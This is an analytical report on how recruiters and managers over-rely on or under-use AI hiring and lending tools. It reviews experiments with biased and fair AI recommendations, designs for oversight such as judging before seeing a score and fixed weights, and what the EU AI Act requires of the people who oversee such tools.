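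The 90% figure means that the favoured group got two of the three interview places in 90% of decisions, not that it got 90% of the interviews. Each favoured applicant therefore had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each equally qualified applicant from the other group had about a 55% chance. Without the AI, all four had about a 75% chance. The effect is still large, because applicants from the other group were about nine times as likely to miss out (45% against 5%).

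The researchers excluded 345 of the 2,300 decisions they collected because the participant had chosen the unqualified applicant. This may have removed some of the people who followed the AI most blindly, since someone who accepted its two recommendations and picked a third applicant without reading the CVs could easily have chosen the unqualified one. The researchers excluded another 429 decisions because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group.

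### Low opinions of the advice

After finishing, participants rated the quality of the recommendations as good, fair or poor. Some who rated it as poor had still followed the advice. When a severely biased AI recommended only non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, participants who gave that rating were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for those jobs than when they had no AI.

The people who called the recommendations unimportant were less consistent. Their choices changed by only 4% on average when a severely biased AI followed a stereotype, recommending white men for well-paid jobs and non-white men for low-paid ones. When the AI did the reverse, their choices changed by 49.3%.

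These results are the nearest thing to direct evidence that people can doubt a tool and still let it influence their decisions. That would be a failure of felt understanding, although nobody had told the participants an error rate. A rating of "poor" is better evidence of this than "not important" because it expresses doubt about the tool itself. People who rate a tool "not important" are describing their own behaviour, and they can be wrong about what influenced them without ever having doubted the tool.

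The evidence has other weaknesses. Participants gave a single rating for all three AIs after the last round, so some may have begun to doubt the advice only after following it. About half rated the recommendations as good, and a minority chose "poor". Wilson and colleagues also present this part of their analysis as exploratory, so it can suggest ideas but not confirm them.

People who doubted the AI may also have had no reason to disagree with it, because the applicants were so similar. Even a tool that is given almost no weight can decide every choice between applicants whom the manager rates equally. Suppose a manager rates applicants A and B at 70 out of 100, and a tool that the manager hardly trusts rates A at 80 and B at 40. If the manager gives the tool a weight of 0.05, the combined ratings are 70.5 for A and 68.5 for B, and A gets the interview. If the manager had first rated B at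 75, B would have stayed ahead by 73.25 to 70.5.

Participants in the experiment had to leave out one of four good applicants. Anyone who thought the AI was only slightly better than a coin toss could sensibly have used it to break the tie. The researchers also mentioned in the instructions that they had removed or altered some of the applicants' details to protect privacy, so some participants may have assumed that the AI had seen the full versions.

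Tie-breaking can't explain everything, however, because it would produce the same shift whichever group the AI favoured. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices far more when the AI went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is obvious. If so, these participants may have noticed the AI's bias when it matched the familiar stereotype but missed it otherwise.

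A stronger test would have the AI recommend a clearly worse applicant. The experiment included an unqualified applicant, but the AI never recommended him, so the results don't show whether people would follow a tool when the CVs gave them a good reason not to.

The experiment also tested whether taking an implicit association test could reduce bias. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words such as "competent" or "unskilled", and some employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Some participants took it before choosing applicants, and the rest took it afterwards. The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, announced that bias dropped 13% when participants took the test first.

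The evidence for that drop is weak. The 13% is the rise in preference for Black applicants for well-paid jobs. The rise for Hispanic applicants was similar, but for Asian applicants the change appeared in low-paid jobs instead. Task order significantly altered the link between a job's status and the race of the people chosen, but no comparison between individual pairs of conditions was significant, and the effect did not depend significantly on what the AI recommended. The test may have changed how people thought about race and jobs without making them less likely to follow the AI's recommendations.

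### Professionals with a fair AI and a biased one

Gaudeul and colleagues ran a larger experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Unlike most of Wilson and colleagues' participants, these professionals worked in the fields where people make such decisions.

First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They did as many sums as they could in five minutes, then received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones did not. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, either with the help of one of the AIs or without any. They earned more if they chose well. The researchers told those with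 an AI which kind it was, and warned those with a generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no visible effect. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and rated both as equally fair. But they followed neither very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

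This low reliance cost them money. Human resources professionals without an AI hired people who did 59.1 sums on average, about the same as if they had chosen at random. Those with the generic AI hired people who averaged 59.9, but following its advice every time would have raised the average to 64.8. The AI's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants the professionals were judging.

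The EU Policy Lab's early summary, *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reported that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. A figure of 55% for both AIs is consistent with both summaries, even though they seem to conflict, because the overseers mostly ignored both AIs and did so to the same extent.

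Even a small influence matters if it is always in the same direction, so "largely ignored" is still misleading. Following advice 55% of the time instead of 50% changes about 50 choices in every 1,000, and the same group may lose out in most of them. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those with the fair AI. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and the professionals who used it chose Italians less often.

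The team's publications differ on how the generic AI affected women's chances. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The detailed results in the full report show that the preference for women weakened overall and reversed among male professionals.

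The conference paper attributes the results to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. It argues that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more when its recommendations matched those preferences. The evidence that they followed it selectively is mixed. People who had said they preferred men or Germans did choose them more often, but this link was no stronger with an AI than without one. The full report is also inconsistent about the AI that favoured Germans, stating in one place that it influenced Germans more and in another that it influenced Italians more.

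The professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than those who said they had not.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why a warning about discrimination might make little difference. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests and instructions before their own view of what was fair. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." If employees leave fairness to company policy while the company relies on them to catch discrimination, it may go unchallenged.

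The interviewees also thought they could judge a person's situation better than an AI, especially soft qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. That may be why the professionals followed the AI so little. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override it, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. But they were volunteers looking back on the experiment, and people often justify a choice with reasons that had little influence on it.

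### Recruiters who search beyond the list

In both experiments, people worked briefly with an unfamiliar tool. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters who used a predictive tool in their daily work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job. Since 2023 an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates for each job, which they can use or skip before running their own search. The site hides candidates' names, photos and genders.

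Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. They worked out most candidates' genders from earlier records or first names, and calculated

gender ratio = share of women contacted ÷ share of men contacted

A ratio of 1 means that women and men in the database were equally likely to hear from a recruiter. Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio for the AI alone by assuming that recruiters contacted the people at the top of its list.

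| Who chose the candidates | Gender ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

These recruiters chose a more balanced group from the AI's biased list. They also searched beyond the list, which guards against errors of omission. The last three ratios imply that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list.

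Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce the fairest results. There is good evidence that the recruiters improved on the AI's list, but less that the list improved their own searches. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed. If they skipped it more often for building jobs, for example, that alone could explain the lower ratio in their own searches. The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so a figure below 1 does not prove discrimination.

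The recruiters' choices became more balanced as they looked more closely. Among those who used the list, the ratio was 0.73 for candidates who appeared in the results they viewed, 0.78 for those whose details they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. The ratio also varied from month to month. Kaya and Bogers suspect workload was the reason, because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, but they did not test this. It is also unclear how recruiters corrected an imbalance between men and women when the site hid candidates' genders. They may have guessed gender from other details, or looked for a wider range of experience than the AI selected for.

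### How one person can make both mistakes

A manager can give one tool too little weight and another too much simply by treating them alike. Suppose a manager and a tool both rate employees' potential. If their errors are unrelated and neither consistently rates people too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the tool a weight of

best weight = m² ÷ (m² + t²)

where m is the manager's typical error and t is the tool's. In the table, the manager's ratings typically miss by 10 points, and the manager gives both tools a weight of 0.4.

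| | Good tool | Poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's typical error | 5 points | 20 points |
| Best weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Typical error of the final rating at a weight of 0.4 | 6.3 points | 10 points |
| Typical error of the final rating at the best weight | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |

The manager gives the good tool half the weight it should have and the poor tool twice as much as it should have. As a result, the manager does worse than the good tool would alone and gains nothing from using the poor one. An observer might see algorithm aversion in the first case and automation bias in the second, although the manager behaved the same way in both.

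Real people do adjust to a tool's quality, but often too little, like the bidders in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues.

The weight people give a tool also depends on circumstances that may have little to do with its accuracy.

| | Too little weight is more likely if | Too much weight is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | The person already has a firm view | The options look equal |
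| Feedback | The person has seen the tool make mistakes | Nobody points out its mistakes |
| Task | It seems to need a human touch, like judging an interview | It looks like routine data processing |
| Form of advice | The tool gives a score or a short hint | A chatbot argues for its answer |
| Time | The person can study the case | The person has to hurry |
| Blame | The person answers for the tool's mistakes | The person can blame the tool or the employer |

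The evidence is strongest for feedback and the form of advice, because Jones and colleagues varied both in their experiments with students. The evidence on the type of task comes partly from people's stated preferences. The last two rows, on time pressure and blame, are plausible, but the studies in this section did not vary either one.

The first row may help explain why Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the AI much more than Gaudeul and colleagues' did. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study stated their preferences before they saw any advice, and chose between applicants who differed in visible ways, while Wilson and colleagues' American participants chose among nearly identical CVs. But the experiments also differed in the participants' jobs and pay and in how the AI presented its advice, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

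These conditions can change within a single day. A recruiter who has interviewed four finalists may dismiss the software's ranking of them in the morning, then accept every rejection it suggests when sorting 300 new applications that afternoon. An employer that checked only the decisions about finalists would conclude that the recruiter ignores the software. Urging the recruiter to trust it more could then make the afternoon's decisions worse.

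## Oversight designs and how well they work

People can err by following a tool's wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice, and urging them to trust the tool more, or less, is unlikely to fix both mistakes. An employer can instead change what the tool shows people, when they see it, who has the final say and what they later learn about the results. With a good design, people using the tool make better decisions than either would alone. To achieve that, they have to catch more of the tool's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct advice.

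Let a be the share of cases in which the tool is right. Let g be the share of those cases in which people also end up right, and c the share of the tool's mistakes that they correct. Then

final accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × c

which is higher than the tool's own accuracy only if

a < c ÷ (c + 1 − g)

The manager in the earlier promotion example accepted 90% of the tool's right answers and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the manager would improve only on a tool that is right less than 75% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.4). The manager would raise a tool's accuracy from 70% to 72%, but would not improve on the 80% tool in that example.

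People working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but not better than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to pool 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. An earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a shortfall of 0.23. In that review, combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

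In the newer data, people and AI working together did better when they divided the work. This is only a correlation across very different experiments. The 2026 analysis also left out simple scoring models, so it is weaker evidence about hiring tests that use them.

### Showing how sure the tool is

Recruiters might use a confidence figure for each candidate to decide which recommendations to doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where the AI was either confident and right or unsure and wrong. It was misleading on seven and "medium" on the other five.

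Helpful labels raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, while misleading labels raised it by only 2. Misleading labels made participants more likely to follow wrong advice and much more likely to reject correct advice.

Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but no real tool could match them. When a calibrated tool gives people an 80% chance, it is still wrong about one in five of them. The helpful labels were never wrong, so participants could rely on them to decide which answers to accept. They also appeared on different puzzles from the misleading labels, so some of the difference in results may come from the puzzles themselves. The experiment is good evidence that people follow confident advice and discount unsure advice, but it doesn't show how much a properly calibrated percentage would help. It also shows why a "match score" that merely looks like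 a probability can do harm. An employer should compare a tool's confidence figures with real results before letting recruiters see them.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of each person's ten questions.

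The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they found the correct answer when it was wrong. The last column and the accuracy figure in the first row come from the formula above.

| Task and support | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy | Would beat any AI less accurate than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 51% |
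| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 61% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 42% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 44% |
| LSAT, explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 53% |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 81% |

On the visual puzzles, people without AI got 24.6% right. Every kind of support raised accuracy a great deal, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. On the LSAT questions, AI-written explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than any other support, and only they raised it clearly above the AI's own 60%.

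A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of a question more easily than they can verify a description of a visual pattern. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A recruiter can quickly check an explanation such as "the CV lists no nursing licence", but not "this applicant copes well under pressure".

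Even the best result in the table might not hold for a more accurate tool. If people kept agreeing with the AI and correcting it at the same rates, they would be less accurate than any AI that was right more than 81% of the time. Each kind of support also had only 20 participants. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction on the LSAT questions, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

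A smaller experiment by the same team separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. The 27 participants read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy on visual puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then barely changed when they saw an explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. Although the 76% figure implied that they should usually accept the AI's answer, many kept their own.

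All of these tasks were puzzles that a careful person could solve. Most hiring decisions can't be worked out that way, so the results can't show how the same displays would affect hiring.

### Judging first and looking twice

Another approach keeps the display but changes the order of work. A recruiter reads an application with the score hidden, records a rating, then sees the score and may revise the rating. The score can't influence the recruiter's first reading of the application, and the employer can measure how much weight the recruiter gives it.

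*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this design and two others that interrupt quick acceptance of a tool's suggestions. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

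| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions but also less likely to use correct ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on 75% of the questions. The averages imply that people using the forcing designs chose correctly on about 67% of those questions, compared with 72% when people saw the AI's suggestion at once. In every condition, people's overall accuracy was much lower than the AI's.

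People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the improvement on questions the AI got wrong was significant only among those who said they enjoyed hard thinking. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over a simple delay.

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested whether it matters when people see an automated ranking during personnel selection. Their 122 participants each completed five selection tasks. One group saw the ranking before reading about the applicants, another saw it afterwards, and a third had no ranking. People who saw it afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew faster. This may make the design easier to introduce. But greater confidence does not show that people chose better,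 since the army assessors in Kahneman's story were also confident in their ability. Judging first also saves no reading time, because someone still has to study every application.

Recording a judgement first does not stop people from giving it up too easily. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants answered alone before seeing advice from a language model. The researchers made the advice right about half the time. Some participants saw the advice as the model wrote it. Others saw it with a one-sentence reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so that they had to work it out. The table shows the results for LSAT questions.

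| Form of advice | Followed helpful advice | Resisted harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two columns, and the researchers did not correct for having run many tests. The reminder did not significantly improve the balance when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. None of the changes significantly improved accuracy on either task, and leaving out the answer made people take much longer. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so it may still be worth trying, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time.

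Vetting may be harder to improve in this way. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. That task resembles security vetting more than choosing ingredients does. Wilson and colleagues tried having people take a bias test before choosing applicants, but there is little evidence for this either.

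Prompts may work better if they appear only when people need them. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants solved 30 problems each and rated their trust in an AI assistant from 0 to 10 after each one. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong answers when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right answers, and 40% otherwise.

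The assistant then adapted to each person's level of trust. When trust was below 5, it explained why its answer might be right, and when trust was above 8, it explained why its answer might be wrong. Both changes made decisions more accurate at those moments. A compulsory ten-second pause also helped when trust was high, but a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. Explanations worked less well when they appeared every time, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

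This design addresses both kinds of mistake, but it would be hard to copy in recruitment. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which kept their trust tied to the assistant's record. They also had to report their trust each time, because the researchers could not estimate it well enough from behaviour. Only 20 to 30 people used each version of the assistant for each task.

### Fixed weights and small adjustments

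An employer can also decide how much each piece of evidence will count before anyone applies, instead of leaving that to the manager. It then multiplies each applicant's scores by those weights, adds up the results and ranks applicants by their totals. According to Neumann, Niessen and Meijer, in *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, simple rules like this lead to more accurate decisions than combining the same information "in the head".

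Managers have to set the weights before they meet the applicants, because afterwards they can choose weights that favour one of them. A work sample and an interview might count for 40% each, for example, and a tool's score for 20%.

| | Work sample | Interview | Tool | Total at 40/40/20 | Total at 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 72 |
| Applicant B | 60 | 75 | 85 | 71 | 69.5 |

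Candidate B wins under the agreed weights. A manager who prefers candidate A can reverse that result just by arguing that the work sample deserves another ten points, which sounds reasonable.

Fixed weights would also help the manager in the earlier example, who gave a good tool and a poor one the same weight of 0.4. If the employer had set the weights at 0.8 for the good tool and 0.2 for the poor one, the manager's opinion of the tools would not have affected how much each one counted. Whoever sets the weights still needs to understand the error rates, but they only have to do this once, and they have time to calculate.

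Managers often dislike such rules. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested whether letting people adjust a model's predictions slightly makes them more willing to use it. In its first study, 288 people predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 1 to 100. All of them read that a statistical model's predictions missed by 17.5 points on average. When they had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, only 32% used them. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% did. Both groups knew the same error rate, so the freedom to adjust must have made the difference.

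In another study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its predictions. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 5 or 10 points, and was still 68% when the limit was 2. On average, people adjusted the predictions by less than they were allowed to, moving them by 5 points when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

People who could adjust the model predicted better than those who could not, because more of them used it. The adjustments themselves may not have helped, and the paper notes that people's adjustments often make forecasts worse. But if people can move a prediction by at most 2 points, they can add at most 2 points to its error. Limiting only the number of changes offers less protection. When people ranked states by airline passengers and could change 10 of the model's 20 predictions by any amount, 77% chose the model,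 but the group did no better than people who could not adjust it.

The value of small adjustments therefore depends on what managers would do without them. Adjustments may only add errors if an employer can insist on the rule, but when managers are free to ignore it, a 2-point allowance can get them to use it with little loss of accuracy.

Neumann reached a similar conclusion in doctoral research at the University of Groningen on hiring decisions. In three studies, people who had some say in designing or using a rule were more positive about it and made better decisions. Training in evidence-based decision-making also helped, but the effect soon faded. In *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer found that the most promising earlier studies drew on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic human need. An employer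 could apply this by asking managers to help choose the rule's weights before applications arrive, when nobody has a favourite candidate yet.

A rule can also decide which cases go to a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on the visual puzzles if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, against 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and 60% for the AI. This rule would beat any AI that was right less than 86% of the time, a higher limit than for any design in the earlier table. But the researchers calculated this afterwards from answers people had already given. People who knew they were deciding only the doubtful cases might work harder, or might get bored and stop checking.

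Employers could also require managers to give written reasons for overriding a tool, though the experiments in this section did not test this. A useful form would ask what the manager knows that the tool did not use, since a reason such as "strong CV" may only repeat something the tool has already counted. But if only overrides require a written explanation, busy managers will have a new reason to accept the tool's advice. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances too would make the effort more equal.

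### Scoring traits before forming an impression

Kahneman designed a procedure of this kind in 1955, when the Israeli army asked him to devise an interview for combat soldiers. He was a lieutenant with a degree in psychology and mathematics, and had just read a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl that compared statistical predictions with expert judgement. He described the result in an interview for the Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow*.

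Until then, interviewers had talked to each recruit, formed an impression and given a score. Kahneman had them assess six traits instead, including responsibility and sociability. They asked factual questions about one trait and scored it before moving on to the next. The interviewers, whom the army had chosen for their intelligence, hated this, and one told Kahneman that he was turning them into robots.

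So Kahneman offered a compromise in which interviewers would score all six traits, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be. As Kahneman remembered it, results a few months later showed that the new interview predicted performance much better than the old one. To his surprise, the closing judgement was as accurate as the average of the six scores and added information they lacked, so the army's final score gave equal weight to both.

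The order matters because people form impressions quickly and then spend the rest of an interview justifying them. If an impression comes first, it can affect every later score, and the six scores then reflect the same opinion and together predict little better than one.

This evidence is one man's recollection nearly 70 years later. The reform changed the questions, the scoring and the timing of the impression together, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the delay mattered. But the reform shows how a small concession can keep an unpopular rule in use, much as the adjustable forecasts did. Kahneman's interviewers kept control of half the final score, far more than a 2-point adjustment, and their judgement seems to have been good enough to justify it. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Lovallo and his co-authors, later drew on research about hiring to propose a similar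 procedure for company strategy.

### Creating the feedback that hiring lacks

The students in Jones and colleagues' study became more careful with a bad assistant mainly when they learned the right answers. Recruiters rarely learn them, but an employer could supply some in three ways. The experiments described above did not test these proposals.

An employer could plant files with known answers in a recruiter's normal work. Some could be past employees' applications with names and dates changed, and others could be invented applications that lack an essential qualification but carry a high score. The tool's advice must be correct in some of the files, because otherwise a recruiter who overrode everything would get full marks. If a recruiter catches 3 of 10 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so it is safer to pool results over several months or a whole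 team. This method tests only whether recruiters catch mistakes that are visible in a file, and recruiters who know about the planted files may learn to spot them.

**Reports on past overrides.** Hoffman and colleagues' comparison of hiring managers was in effect an audit of overrides, but it did not test whether managers change their habits after seeing such results. One manager usually makes too few hires for their record to be informative. Suppose 70% of people hired on a tool's advice do well, compared with 50% of those hired against it. An employer would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would have to combine many managers' records to reach that number, and each manager could then say that the average doesn't apply to them. Frequent feedback can also backfire, as it did in the 1986 experiment with school honours.

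**Trial hiring.** An employer could hire a few low scorers at random to find out whom the tool wrongly rejects. In the running example, 40 of the 680 people the tool rejects are suitable. If the employer hired 10 of the 680, there would be a 55% chance that none was suitable, so it could pay for ten trials and learn almost nothing. Giving 50 of the 680 a short work sample would be cheaper and more informative. On average, about 3 of the 50 would be suitable, and the chance of finding none would be only about 5%. Work samples are also imperfect, so the employer would still need to check how well they predict performance.

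### A procedure for 1,000 applicants

Suppose a firm wants to fill 40 posts and receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them from suitable people. It uses both cut-offs of the tool from the earlier examples to divide the applicants into three bands. In practice the firm would have to estimate from earlier hiring rounds how many people in each band are suitable.

| Band | Applicants | Suitable | What happens next |
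|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 100 (71%) | Interview |
| Middle | 180 | 60 (33%) | A recruiter decides who gets an interview |
| Low | 680 | 40 (6%) | Rejection, except for a random 50 |

1. **Set the rules.** Before applications open, managers and a specialist agree on the cut-offs, the interview traits and the weights. The specialist describes each band in whole numbers, including the people who will turn out to be unsuitable, and can use simulated experience to show managers how often that happens.
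2. **Divide the work.** The tool sorts the applicants. The recruiter reads only the middle band, which takes 15 hours at five minutes each. Reading all 1,000 applications would take 83.
3. **Judge first.** The recruiter rates each of the 180 with the tool's score hidden, then sees the score and any reason that the CV can confirm, and makes a final choice.
4. **Plant known cases.** The firm adds 20 files with known answers to the recruiter's pile. The tool's advice is wrong on half of them.
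5. **Sample the rejected.** The firm picks 50 people at random from the low band and gives them a short work sample. Those who do well get an interview. Where the law requires a person to review every rejection, the firm also needs time for the other 630.
6. **Score, then adjust.** Interviewers score each trait separately before giving an overall impression. A fixed formula combines the results into a total out of 100. Managers may move it by up to 2 points, and must give a written reason to go further.
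7. **Report back.** A year later, the firm compares people hired on the formula's advice with people hired against it, and adds the results to those of earlier years.

Suppose the recruiter in step 3 picks 60 people, of whom 36 are suitable. The firm then has 200 people to interview, not counting any from the low band, and 136 of them (68%) are suitable. To judge the recruiter's contribution, the firm should compare the recruiter's 60 picks with the next 60 people in the tool's ranking. If 25 of the tool's 60 would have been suitable, the recruiter has gained the firm 11 suitable candidates, but if 40 would have been, the recruiter has lost it 4.

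| Step | Failure it addresses | Does it work without felt understanding? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the rules | Managers give good and poor tools the same weight | Yes, if the specialist has statistical understanding | Selection research supports fixed rules |
| 2. Divide the work | A recruiter with too many files skips checks | Yes | Calculated from people's answers to puzzles |
| 3. Judge first | The score influences how the recruiter reads the CV | Partly, as the recruiter must still decide when to give way | Mixed results, mostly outside hiring |
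| 4. Plant known cases | Nobody notices that the recruiter misses errors | Yes for measuring the problem, not for curing it | Proposal |
| 5. Sample the rejected | Nobody sees the good applicants whom the tool missed | Yes | Proposal |
| 6. Score, then adjust | First impressions take over, or managers reject the formula | Yes | Kahneman's recollection, and experiments on forecasting |
| 7. Report back | Managers overestimate their own judgement | Only if the firm uses the results to change the rules | Proposal |

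The interviews take the most time, at 100 hours for 200 people if each lasts half an hour. The firm could also test whether the recruiter's 15 hours lead to better choices than the tool's. It would split the middle band at random, have the recruiter choose 30 people from one half, use the tool to choose 30 from the other, and not tell the interviewers how each person was chosen. If 60% of the recruiter's choices and 42% of the tool's were suitable, and the interviews could reliably identify suitable people, the firm would need about four rounds of hiring to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

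## What the law expects human overseers to understand

An employer can decide how much its recruiters need to know about a tool's mistakes, but European Union law will soon set some of those requirements. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems for recruiting, selecting or promoting people as "high-risk". It places some duties on the provider, the company that develops the system, and others on the deployer, which here is the employer.

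A tool can be high-risk even if recruiters are free to override it. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of software that ranks candidates. Recruiters may depart from the ranking, but the software is high-risk because the ranking is still a primary input to their decisions. Another example is a background check that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews each case, but the Commission notes that the label heavily influences who advances in practice. Software that only schedules interviews, or checks a professional licence against an official register, is exempt. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so it may not cover the vetting of intelligence staff.

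### The duties and what they leave out

The duties that matter most to overseers are in *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* of the Act, which the Commission publishes on separate pages.

| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" |
| 14 | Provider | A system whose overseers can "correctly interpret" its output and "disregard, override or reverse" it |
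| 14 | Provider | A system whose overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias |
| 26 | Employer | Overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" |

Article 13 does not specify which accuracy figure the provider must give. The provider of the tool in the running example could truthfully report 80% accuracy to every customer, even one with only 50 suitable applicants in 1,000, for whom just 17% of the tool's recommendations would be correct.

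The provider must also disclose known circumstances that may affect accuracy. This tool correctly classifies 80% of suitable applicants and 80% of unsuitable ones, so the base rate doesn't affect its accuracy, and a provider could argue that it need not disclose the base rate. A regulator might answer that Article 13 also requires information for interpreting the output "where applicable", and that recruiters can't interpret a recommendation without the base rate. The provider must give figures for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", which is a weaker requirement than the error profile for every group that Cofone and Strandburg propose.

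Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They believe Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name any cognitive bias. The article has no matching duty to make overseers aware that they might reject good advice, although the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study lost workers that way. The Act also normally requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for hiring.

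Employers that use a high-risk system must tell applicants and workers that they are using it, and must keep its logs for at least six months. An employer that reviews new staff after a year would need to keep the logs longer, as far as data protection law allows, to check whether its recruiters were right to override the system.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force less than a week earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

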